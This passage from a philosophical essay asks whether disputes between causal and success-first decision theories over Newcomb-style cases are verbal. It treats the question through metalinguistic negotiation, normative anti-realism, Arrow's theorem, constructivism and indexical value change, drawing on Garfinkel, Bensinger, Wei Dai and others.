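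Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. They argue that two people can use a word with different meanings and still disagree about how best to use it, which they call a "metalinguistic negotiation". The speakers don't usually say that they are discussing a word. Each uses it the way he favors, which puts pressure on the other to do the same. If the missionary persuades the islanders to stop calling scalp collectors "good", he will also have changed whom they praise, because "good" is the word they use to praise people.

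On their account, this is possible because people disagree when their attitudes conflict, and attitudes include intentions and desires as well as beliefs. The conflict doesn't have to appear in the literal meaning of what they say. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett suggest that many debates within philosophy are best understood this way.

The argument about "rational" could be one of them. Suppose a causal theorist uses the word for acts with the best expected effects, and a success-first theorist uses it for acts that belong to the most successful policy. When the first says that taking both boxes is rational and the second says that it isn't, both may be right in their own sense. But each may also want people to choose the acts she calls rational and to criticise anyone who doesn't. They can't both get what they want when the act with the best expected effects isn't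 part of the most successful policy.

On this account, Christiano can be correct that the two sides use "right" differently but wrong to conclude that they disagree about little else. Plunkett and Sundell, in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, say that it takes substantial further argument to infer from a genuine disagreement that the two sides share a meaning. They say it also takes further argument to infer from a difference in meaning that there is no genuine disagreement. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, similarly finds no strict logical relation between whether a dispute is merely verbal and whether it lacks substance, using a notion of substance developed from the philosopher Theodore Sider's work.

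But an argument about how to use a word isn't always an argument about what to do. Marques claims in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values or norms. Both claims seem to hold in decision theory. Two editors who would both take the right-hand box in the Bomb case might still argue about which definition of "rational" to print in a glossary, because one prefers the shorter definition and the other the more familiar one. And even if nobody had a word for "rational", the editors would still disagree about what to do with someone who would take the left-hand box.

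## Normative anti-realism and the choice of success

People who give opposite advice to the agent in the Bomb case usually think their own advice is correct. For either side to be right, there has to be a fact about which box she should take. Normative realism is the view that there are objective facts about what one should do, and normative anti-realism denies this. If anti-realism is true, nobody can defend success, or any rival standard for decisions, by claiming that it is the true standard.

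### Realism and three ways to deny it

Realists think that facts about what we should do don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. Some realists identify these facts with ordinary ones, such as facts about what would satisfy an agent's desires. In *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel has in mind a more demanding view, taken mainly from Parfit, on which nobody can define "should" in other terms. On this view, someone could know everything about an agent's psychology, choice and winnings and still wonder whether she chose as she should have.

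Philosophers deny normative realism in three main ways. Error theorists think people who call an act rational are trying to describe a normative fact, but that no such facts exist. Expressivists think these people are expressing an attitude towards the act, much as they might by cheering. Constructivists think an act can be rational for an agent, but only because of her own point of view, for example because of what she would accept if she reasoned carefully from her values.

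| View | Meaning of "one-boxing is rational" | Can it be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | One-boxing is what the agent should do, whatever anyone thinks | Yes |
| Error theory | The same as for realists | No, and "two-boxing is rational" is false too |
| Expressivism | Roughly, "Hurrah for one-boxing!" | Not in the way a description can |
| Constructivism | One-boxing follows from the agent's own point of view | Yes, for some agents and perhaps not for others |

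Simple versions of expressivism have trouble with logically complex sentences. Garfinkel's example is "It's not true that either you should do X or you should do Y", which doesn't seem to express support for anything.

Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a form of anti-realism. Garfinkel would probably count it as realist, because it implies that there are facts about what people should do. Others call a view anti-realist if it makes these facts depend on someone's attitudes. On either classification, constructivists deny that the same answer must be correct for two agents with different values.

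### Disputes that are not verbal but have no answer

Christiano argues that the dispute is partly verbal. In his summary, Bensinger takes this argument to imply also that there is no objective answer to whether we should judge decision theories by their success. But either claim can be true without the other. Suppose one person says that taking Left is rational in the Bomb case, and another denies it.

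| | There is a fact about which box she should take | There is no such fact |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute is verbal | Both would tell her to take Right. One calls Left "rational" only because it belongs to the best policy. Their shared advice is either correct or incorrect. | Both would tell her to take Right, and they differ only about a word. Their advice is neither correct nor incorrect. |
| The dispute is not verbal | They mean the same thing by "rational" and give her different advice. At most one of them is correct. | They give her different advice and neither is correct, but she still can't follow both. |

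Anti-realists can explain in several ways how two people could disagree substantively without any fact to be right about, as the bottom right cell requires. An error theorist can say that both people are making the same kind of mistake, like two people arguing about which god causes thunder. An expressivist can say that their attitudes conflict, like those of two people who share a car but want to drive to different towns. Carlsmith seems to hold a position of this kind, because he is inclined to think that there are no objective facts about what people should do, but he considers the dispute between CDT and its rivals substantive.

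An argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Garfinkel quotes, helps explain why people combine the two claims. Huemer believes in normative facts that we can't reduce to ordinary ones. He thinks that philosophers who reject such facts have merely semantic disputes with one another, because they all agree about what the world contains. Causal theorists and supporters of UDT would give conflicting advice even if they agreed about every fact. Someone who overlooks this conflict might reason as Huemer does, and conclude that if there are no irreducible normative facts, the two sides have only words to argue about, since they agree about who gets how much money.

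Christiano's evidence, that people with different theories would build the same AI, is therefore some reason to think their dispute is verbal. It isn't evidence about whether there are objective facts, because people can agree about what to build either way.

### Looking for the correct theory without believing in one

Garfinkel argues that anti-realism is hard to reconcile with research into the correct decision theory. He had the impression that many people in the rationalist community were anti-realists, yet the community's papers argue that CDT and EDT are incorrect and that FDT is better. He compares this to an atheist who enthusiastically follows theological debates about which god is true.

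In the comments, he asks what anti-realists could be disagreeing about in Newcomb's problem. He considers three questions:

- How much money will the agent most likely get, given that she takes one box? The answer is a million dollars.
- Would she get more if she took both boxes and their contents stayed the same? Yes.
- Would she get more if she had been born a two-boxer and everything else at her birth had been the same? No.

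Supporters of all the theories give the same answers. A realist can say that they disagree about a further question, which is how many boxes the agent should take. If that question has no answer, there is no correct criterion of rightness, and neither R_CDT nor R_UDT is true.

Anti-realism doesn't favor success over other standards. If there are no facts about what is rational, it doesn't follow that we may as well do whatever works. Garfinkel criticises a similar inference in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays that, as he reads it, rejects "shoulds" and then tells readers to do what they want. If there is nothing we should do, it isn't true that we should do what we want, any more than that we should do anything else. The same objection applies to the argument from the poverty of CDT's followers, since one of its premises is that agents should follow whichever procedure will earn them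 the most.

Someone could try to avoid this problem by defining the rational act as the successful one. Garfinkel gives the example of a $1 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of paying $1,000,000,001. Its expected profit is a billionth of a dollar, so buying it maximises expected winnings, but the buyer will almost certainly lose her dollar. The rational act therefore can't simply be what a winner would do. We could instead define it as the act that maximises expected winnings. But then "it is rational to maximise expected winnings" would be true by definition, and someone who thought it irrational to buy the ticket would be contradicting herself, though she seems to have an intelligible view about risk.

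The standard axioms of expected utility don't settle the matter. They require only that an agent maximise the expected value of some function, which could be the square root of the money. By that measure, keeping the dollar is worth 1 and the ticket is worth about 0.00003.

Bensinger reads Yudkowsky's essay as a warning to people who care so much about being "rational" that they lose sight of what they wanted. He denies that Yudkowsky was trying to define "rational" when he said that rational agents should win. This reading avoids Garfinkel's objection to the definition. The warning is also good advice for someone whose idea of rationality keeps her from getting what she values. But a causal theorist in front of two full boxes can say that she is following this advice, because she wants money and the second box contains another $1,000.

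### Replies to Garfinkel

In the comments on *Realism and Rationality*, the participant who had compared the conflict between principles to Arrow's theorem argues that anti-realists can use words like "should" loosely. He thinks the ordinary idea of what is right combines several things, such as having the best results, winning other people's approval and following God's commands, and that no rule satisfies all of them. In his view we can still use such words, just as a physicist can say that two events happened at the same time without believing in absolute simultaneity. Similarly, a compass is useful for finding north even though the magnetic and geographic poles are in different places.

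But he adds that in Greenland a compass may point well away from the Earth's axis, so a traveler there has to say which north she means. Newcomb's problem raises a similar difficulty for decision theory, because the act with the best effects is not the one that the most successful people choose. His reply therefore explains how an anti-realist can call an everyday choice rational, but not how she can call one theory correct where the theories disagree.

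Another commenter suggests that claims about rationality are often factual claims about how to achieve a goal. Someone who says you should plan carefully if you want to get away with murder isn't recommending murder. Similarly, "if you want to understand the world, be a Bayesian" may just mean that Bayesian methods work best for that purpose.

Garfinkel thinks that such sentences often mean more than this. Someone could accept that a Bayesian's beliefs would approach the truth if she had unlimited experience and computing power, but still recommend a more cautious method to people with short lives, to reduce their risk of being badly wrong. If this disagreement is intelligible, the recommendation to be a Bayesian isn't just a report of the mathematical result. The commenter answers that the recommendation also includes the factual assumption that methods which work well with unlimited resources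 tend to work well without them.

This seems right about the Bayesian example, but it doesn't identify a correct decision theory. "If you want money, take one box" could mean that people who take one box end up richer, which is true, or that leaving the other box makes them richer, which is false. An anti-realist can accept both facts, but she then has two conflicting conditional recommendations.

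Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on anti-realism, thinks that anti-realists can have other reasons to study decision theory. They may enjoy organising their intuitions, and they can learn how much causation matters to what they care about. Garfinkel claims that anti-realism undermines itself, because if it is true, it isn't true that we should believe it. Gloor replies that an anti-realist can keep every belief she finds convincing and stop asking for objective reasons to hold it. This explains why someone might work on decision theory without believing in normative facts, but what she learns about her own intuitions may not apply to someone with different ones.

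Wei Dai doubts that many people deny every kind of normative fact. In his experience, people are more often realists about rationality and anti-realists about morality. A commenter also cited a 2016 survey of the rationalist community, in which 39.5% of respondents who chose one of five views about morality favored constructivism, 28.2% subjectivism and 17.7% a strong form of realism. Only 9.5% chose non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism, and 5.1% chose error theory. Garfinkel accepted that his impression had been skewed. He still thinks that most arguments against moral facts also apply to facts about rationality, because the nature of both kinds of fact, and how we could know about them, is equally mysterious.

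Wei Dai suggests that there may be a normative fact about which starting probabilities a Bayesian should have, and that "winning" may also depend on a normative fact. If the universe has many branches, a policy may win in some and lose in others, so we need to decide how much weight to give each branch before we can say which policy wins overall. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace facts about rationality with facts about success. For example, in the version of counterfactual mugging about an ancient legend, the better policy depends on whether the agent should have started with a probability of 50% or 0.5%.

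### Which question a theory answers

The essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues directly that no decision theory is the correct one. It compares the debate to an argument about the best programming language and contrasts it with an argument about the chemical structure of benzene. The obvious way to compare two theories is to see which leads to better results for the agent, but the essay lists eight things this could mean. Here are four of them, applied to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who studies the finished agent:

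| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| If a miracle overrode the agent's makeup at the moment of choice, which choice would give her more? | Two boxes |
| Which choice do the richer agents actually make? | One box |
| If a miracle changed her makeup when it was first formed, which kind of agent would get more? | The kind that takes one box |
| Which programmers build agents that do better? | Those who build one-boxers |

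These questions are close to Greene's experiments with acts and theories, but the essay also distinguishes choosing as a theory recommends from adopting the theory. Suppose a demon takes $2,000,000 from everyone who has adopted EDT, but nothing from people who take one box out of habit. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the habitual one-boxers gain $990,000 on average, while EDT's followers lose $1,010,000. EDT recommends the choice that richer people make, but adopting it leaves people much poorer. Greene would exclude the demon as unfair. According to the essay, whether to exclude him depends on what we want a theory for, and once the question is precise, there is nothing left to debate.

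Its argument that our intuitions can't choose among these questions is less convincing. Suppose someone falls off the Empire State Building, and "Floating Decision Theory" tells her to float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but this doesn't support the theory, because floating isn't a real option. The essay claims that Newcomb's problem is similar, because if the predictor can foresee what the agent will do, it is physically impossible for her to do anything else.

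But a falling person can't float, whatever she decides, while the agent in Newcomb's problem will take both boxes if she decides to. The essay acknowledges that every real choice is predictable in this way, apart from quantum randomness. If predictability made options unreal, the options in ordinary decisions would be unreal too. One commenter adds that a decision theory is meant to handle the options an agent has. Floating would be good advice for the falling person if she remembered that she was wearing flying boots.

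Another commenter thinks chemistry is a better comparison than programming languages. Before modern chemistry, metalworkers, cooks and alchemists had different ways of thinking about materials, and it might have seemed that none was best. Chemists then discovered elements and molecules, which turned out to be far more useful than the earlier ideas. Decision theory has already had discoveries of this kind, such as probability theory and Nash equilibrium, and the commenter expects more.

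A third commenter disputes the essay's comparison with models of computation, such as Turing machines. We can prove that some of these models are more powerful than others, even though we don't ask which is the true one. Decision theories might have a similar partial ordering, with one theory above another if it is simply better.

A later commenter objects to both comparisons. We can call chemistry useful because we know what we want to make, but calling a decision theory "better" requires a criterion. The commenter also notes that people use EDT to argue that we should cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse, which treats EDT as a guide to what we should do and not just as a useful abstraction.

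I think the essay is right that "does better" is incomplete until we say which comparison we mean. A realist can accept this and still think that one of the comparisons determines what an agent should do. The essay says the burden is on her to provide evidence that one does, but it doesn't claim to prove her wrong.

### What could make a principle correct

Bensinger similarly challenges Garfinkel to say what would make Don't Make Things Worse correct. He imagines alien species that disagree about various claims, and explains how he would tell which is right. He could examine some carbon to find out whether its atoms have six protons, and consult the rules of chess to find out whether pawns can move backwards. If the species disagree about whether suffering is valuable for its own sake, he can choose a group, such as human beings, and find out what its members value. But he doesn't see what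 he could examine to find out whether Don't Make Things Worse is true.

Bensinger adds that human brains didn't evolve a detector for normative facts. Garfinkel finds a similar argument by the philosopher Sharon Street very hard to answer. Natural selection didn't favor people whose normative intuitions were accurate, so it is hard to explain why our intuitions would match normative facts that don't depend on us. The argument applies to Don't Make Things Worse. Our ancestors rarely met reliable predictors, and those who refused to give up things for nothing probably did well, so the principle would seem obvious to us whether or not it was true. But No Self-Effacement also rests partly on intuition, so the argument doesn't favor either principle.

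Garfinkel replies that some concepts must be basic. A dictionary can't define every word without going in circles, and Parfit thought we can explain what a reason is only by giving examples, such as everyone's reason to avoid agony. Garfinkel says that philosophers who use "rational" in this sense explicitly deny that they mean "successful", and he thinks we should believe them, even if their question turns out to be confused.

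Bensinger thinks "reason" is less mysterious than this. He describes a robot that needs a word for how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, and uses the same word for how strongly a hypothesis supports an action. When it meets another robot and they agree on a shared goal, they also use the word for whatever supports actions that serve that goal. The word then works much like our word "reason". His story helps show how people could come to talk about reasons without detecting any special facts. But it can't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem. If one robot followed CDT and the other UDT, they could share a goal and all their evidence but use the word for different acts.

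### Arrow's theorem and the properties we want

Garfinkel also has to answer the comparison with Arrow's theorem, that no voting system can meet every reasonable condition. Majority voting illustrates the difficulty. Suppose three voters rank the candidates as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. We want the group's ranking to follow the majority on each pair and not to go in a circle, but here it can't do both.

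Perhaps no criterion of rightness can have every property we want, since Don't Make Things Worse conflicts with No Self-Effacement. Schwarz discusses a related conflict in academic decision theory in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. Two-boxers rely on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, and CDT appears to violate some attractive principles of this kind.

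Garfinkel responds by dropping one of the properties and keeping the concept, as in his example of the politician. He gives a parallel from ethics. Someone may believe that maximising happiness is always ethical and that torture is always unethical, and then think of a case in which only torture would maximise happiness. She can give up one of these beliefs without deciding that nothing is ethical.

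This answer shows that the conflict doesn't refute realism, but it gives us no reason to accept realism. Garfinkel seems to take realism seriously because questions about what to do feel as if they have answers. The participant who made the comparison suspects that normativity is a jumble of overlapping things that sometimes diverge. That would also explain why most such questions seem to have answers and a few strange ones don't.

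If he is right, we might choose a criterion to suit a purpose, as we choose a voting system. But that wouldn't help an agent who can see the bomb, because she still has to take one of the boxes.

### Choosing by one's own values

An anti-realist agent could choose between the theories by asking which suits her own values. This could mean asking which theory will get her more of what she wants, or which way of deciding she likes best. Bensinger thinks decision theory is about the first question. Supporters of CDT and FDT each think the other side is making a mistake, not merely that it has different tastes.

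The two questions are hard to separate if an agent cares about how her life goes as well as where it ends up. A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* imagines someone who buys a sedan for $10,000, pays $5 to exchange it for a motorcycle and another $5 to exchange that for a sports car, then sells the sports car for $9,995. She has lost $15 and has no vehicle, as if someone had exploited her inconsistent preferences. But she has enjoyed three vehicles in four days and may consider the money well spent. The commenter adds that people can also have preferences about how risky or complicated their decisions are, so the best approach may vary from person to person.

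Street's constructivism makes this idea more precise. On her view, an agent has a reason to do something if this follows, given the ordinary facts, from the agent's own standpoint, which consists of the agent's judgments about what they have reason to do. What it means to value something determines what follows. For example, someone who claims to value a goal but sees no reason to take the steps they know are necessary for it doesn't really value it. Street denies that any particular goal follows merely from valuing things, so two people can have very different reasons without either being mistaken.

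This gives Bensinger an answer about what could make a principle correct. Don't Make Things Worse would be correct for an agent if it followed from her standpoint. But the requirement to take the necessary steps doesn't settle how many boxes she should take. She wants a million dollars, and she needs to know whether taking one box is a step towards getting it. A causal theorist will say it isn't, because taking one box doesn't put anything in it, while a supporter of FDT will say it is, because her choice matches the output of the predictor's model of her.

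Her other judgments may settle the question, but other people's judgments may settle it differently. Garfinkel finds Don't Make Things Worse more compelling than No Self-Effacement. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, considers a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. If both would still think so after careful reflection, constructivism seems to imply that R_CDT is closer to the truth for Garfinkel and R_UDT for Demski. A success-first theory could then be correct for some people, but its supporters couldn't say that everyone else is mistaken.

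### When learning changes what an agent cares about

This approach assumes that an agent has one set of values. Wei Dai questions that assumption in his comments on the Bomb case. Before the prediction, the agent cares about both the possibilities in which she finds a bomb and those in which she doesn't. Once she sees the bomb, she cares only about the possibilities in which it is there. Dai describes this as a change in her utility function, and thinks it explains why taking Left is better from her earlier point of view and worse from her later one.

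We can make this more precise with counterfactual mugging. Let h be how much weight the agent gives to the possibility that the coin landed heads, and t how much she gives to tails. A policy of paying is then worth:

h × $10,000 − t × $100

Before the toss, both weights are 0.5, so she favors a policy of paying. If she sees tails and updates, then h = 0 and t = 1, so paying is worth −$100. She would pay if she still gave heads more than 1% of the weight she gives tails.

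The weights in the formula could represent either what she believes or what she cares about. On the ordinary view, she cares about the same things throughout and has only learned that the coin didn't land heads, so her later self is better informed and has the better claim to decide. On Wei Dai's description, learning has also narrowed what she cares about, and her earlier self could reasonably object to the change.

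The change is easier to see with copies. Suppose a selfish person knows that someone will copy her tomorrow, and that one of the resulting people will then be able to pay $100 to give the other $10,000. Today she cares about both equally, so she wants the one who can pay to do so. Tomorrow that person will care only about herself and will refuse. If the original could change her successors' values today, she would make them less selfish.

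Values that refer to "me" in this way are called indexical. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai points out that such values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who has them would want to change them. UDT avoids the problem only by assuming that agents don't have them. Dai thinks people do seem to have them, and isn't sure UDT is even on the right track.

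A similar question comes up whenever an agent expects her values to change, even if nobody is predicting or copying her. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) notes that standard decision theory doesn't specify whether she should use her present utilities or her future ones. In some cases it seems right to use the present ones, in others the future ones, and in others both.

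Constructivists therefore have to say which of an agent's standpoints counts. If it is her standpoint when she acts, then once she has seen tails she has no reason to pay unless she still cares about what would have happened on heads, or about keeping to her earlier plan. If it is her earlier standpoint, she has a reason to pay that she may no longer recognise as her own. A success-first theorist who measures results from before the toss favours the earlier standpoint, but an agent who has stopped caring about heads has no reason, given her present values, to accept that measurement.
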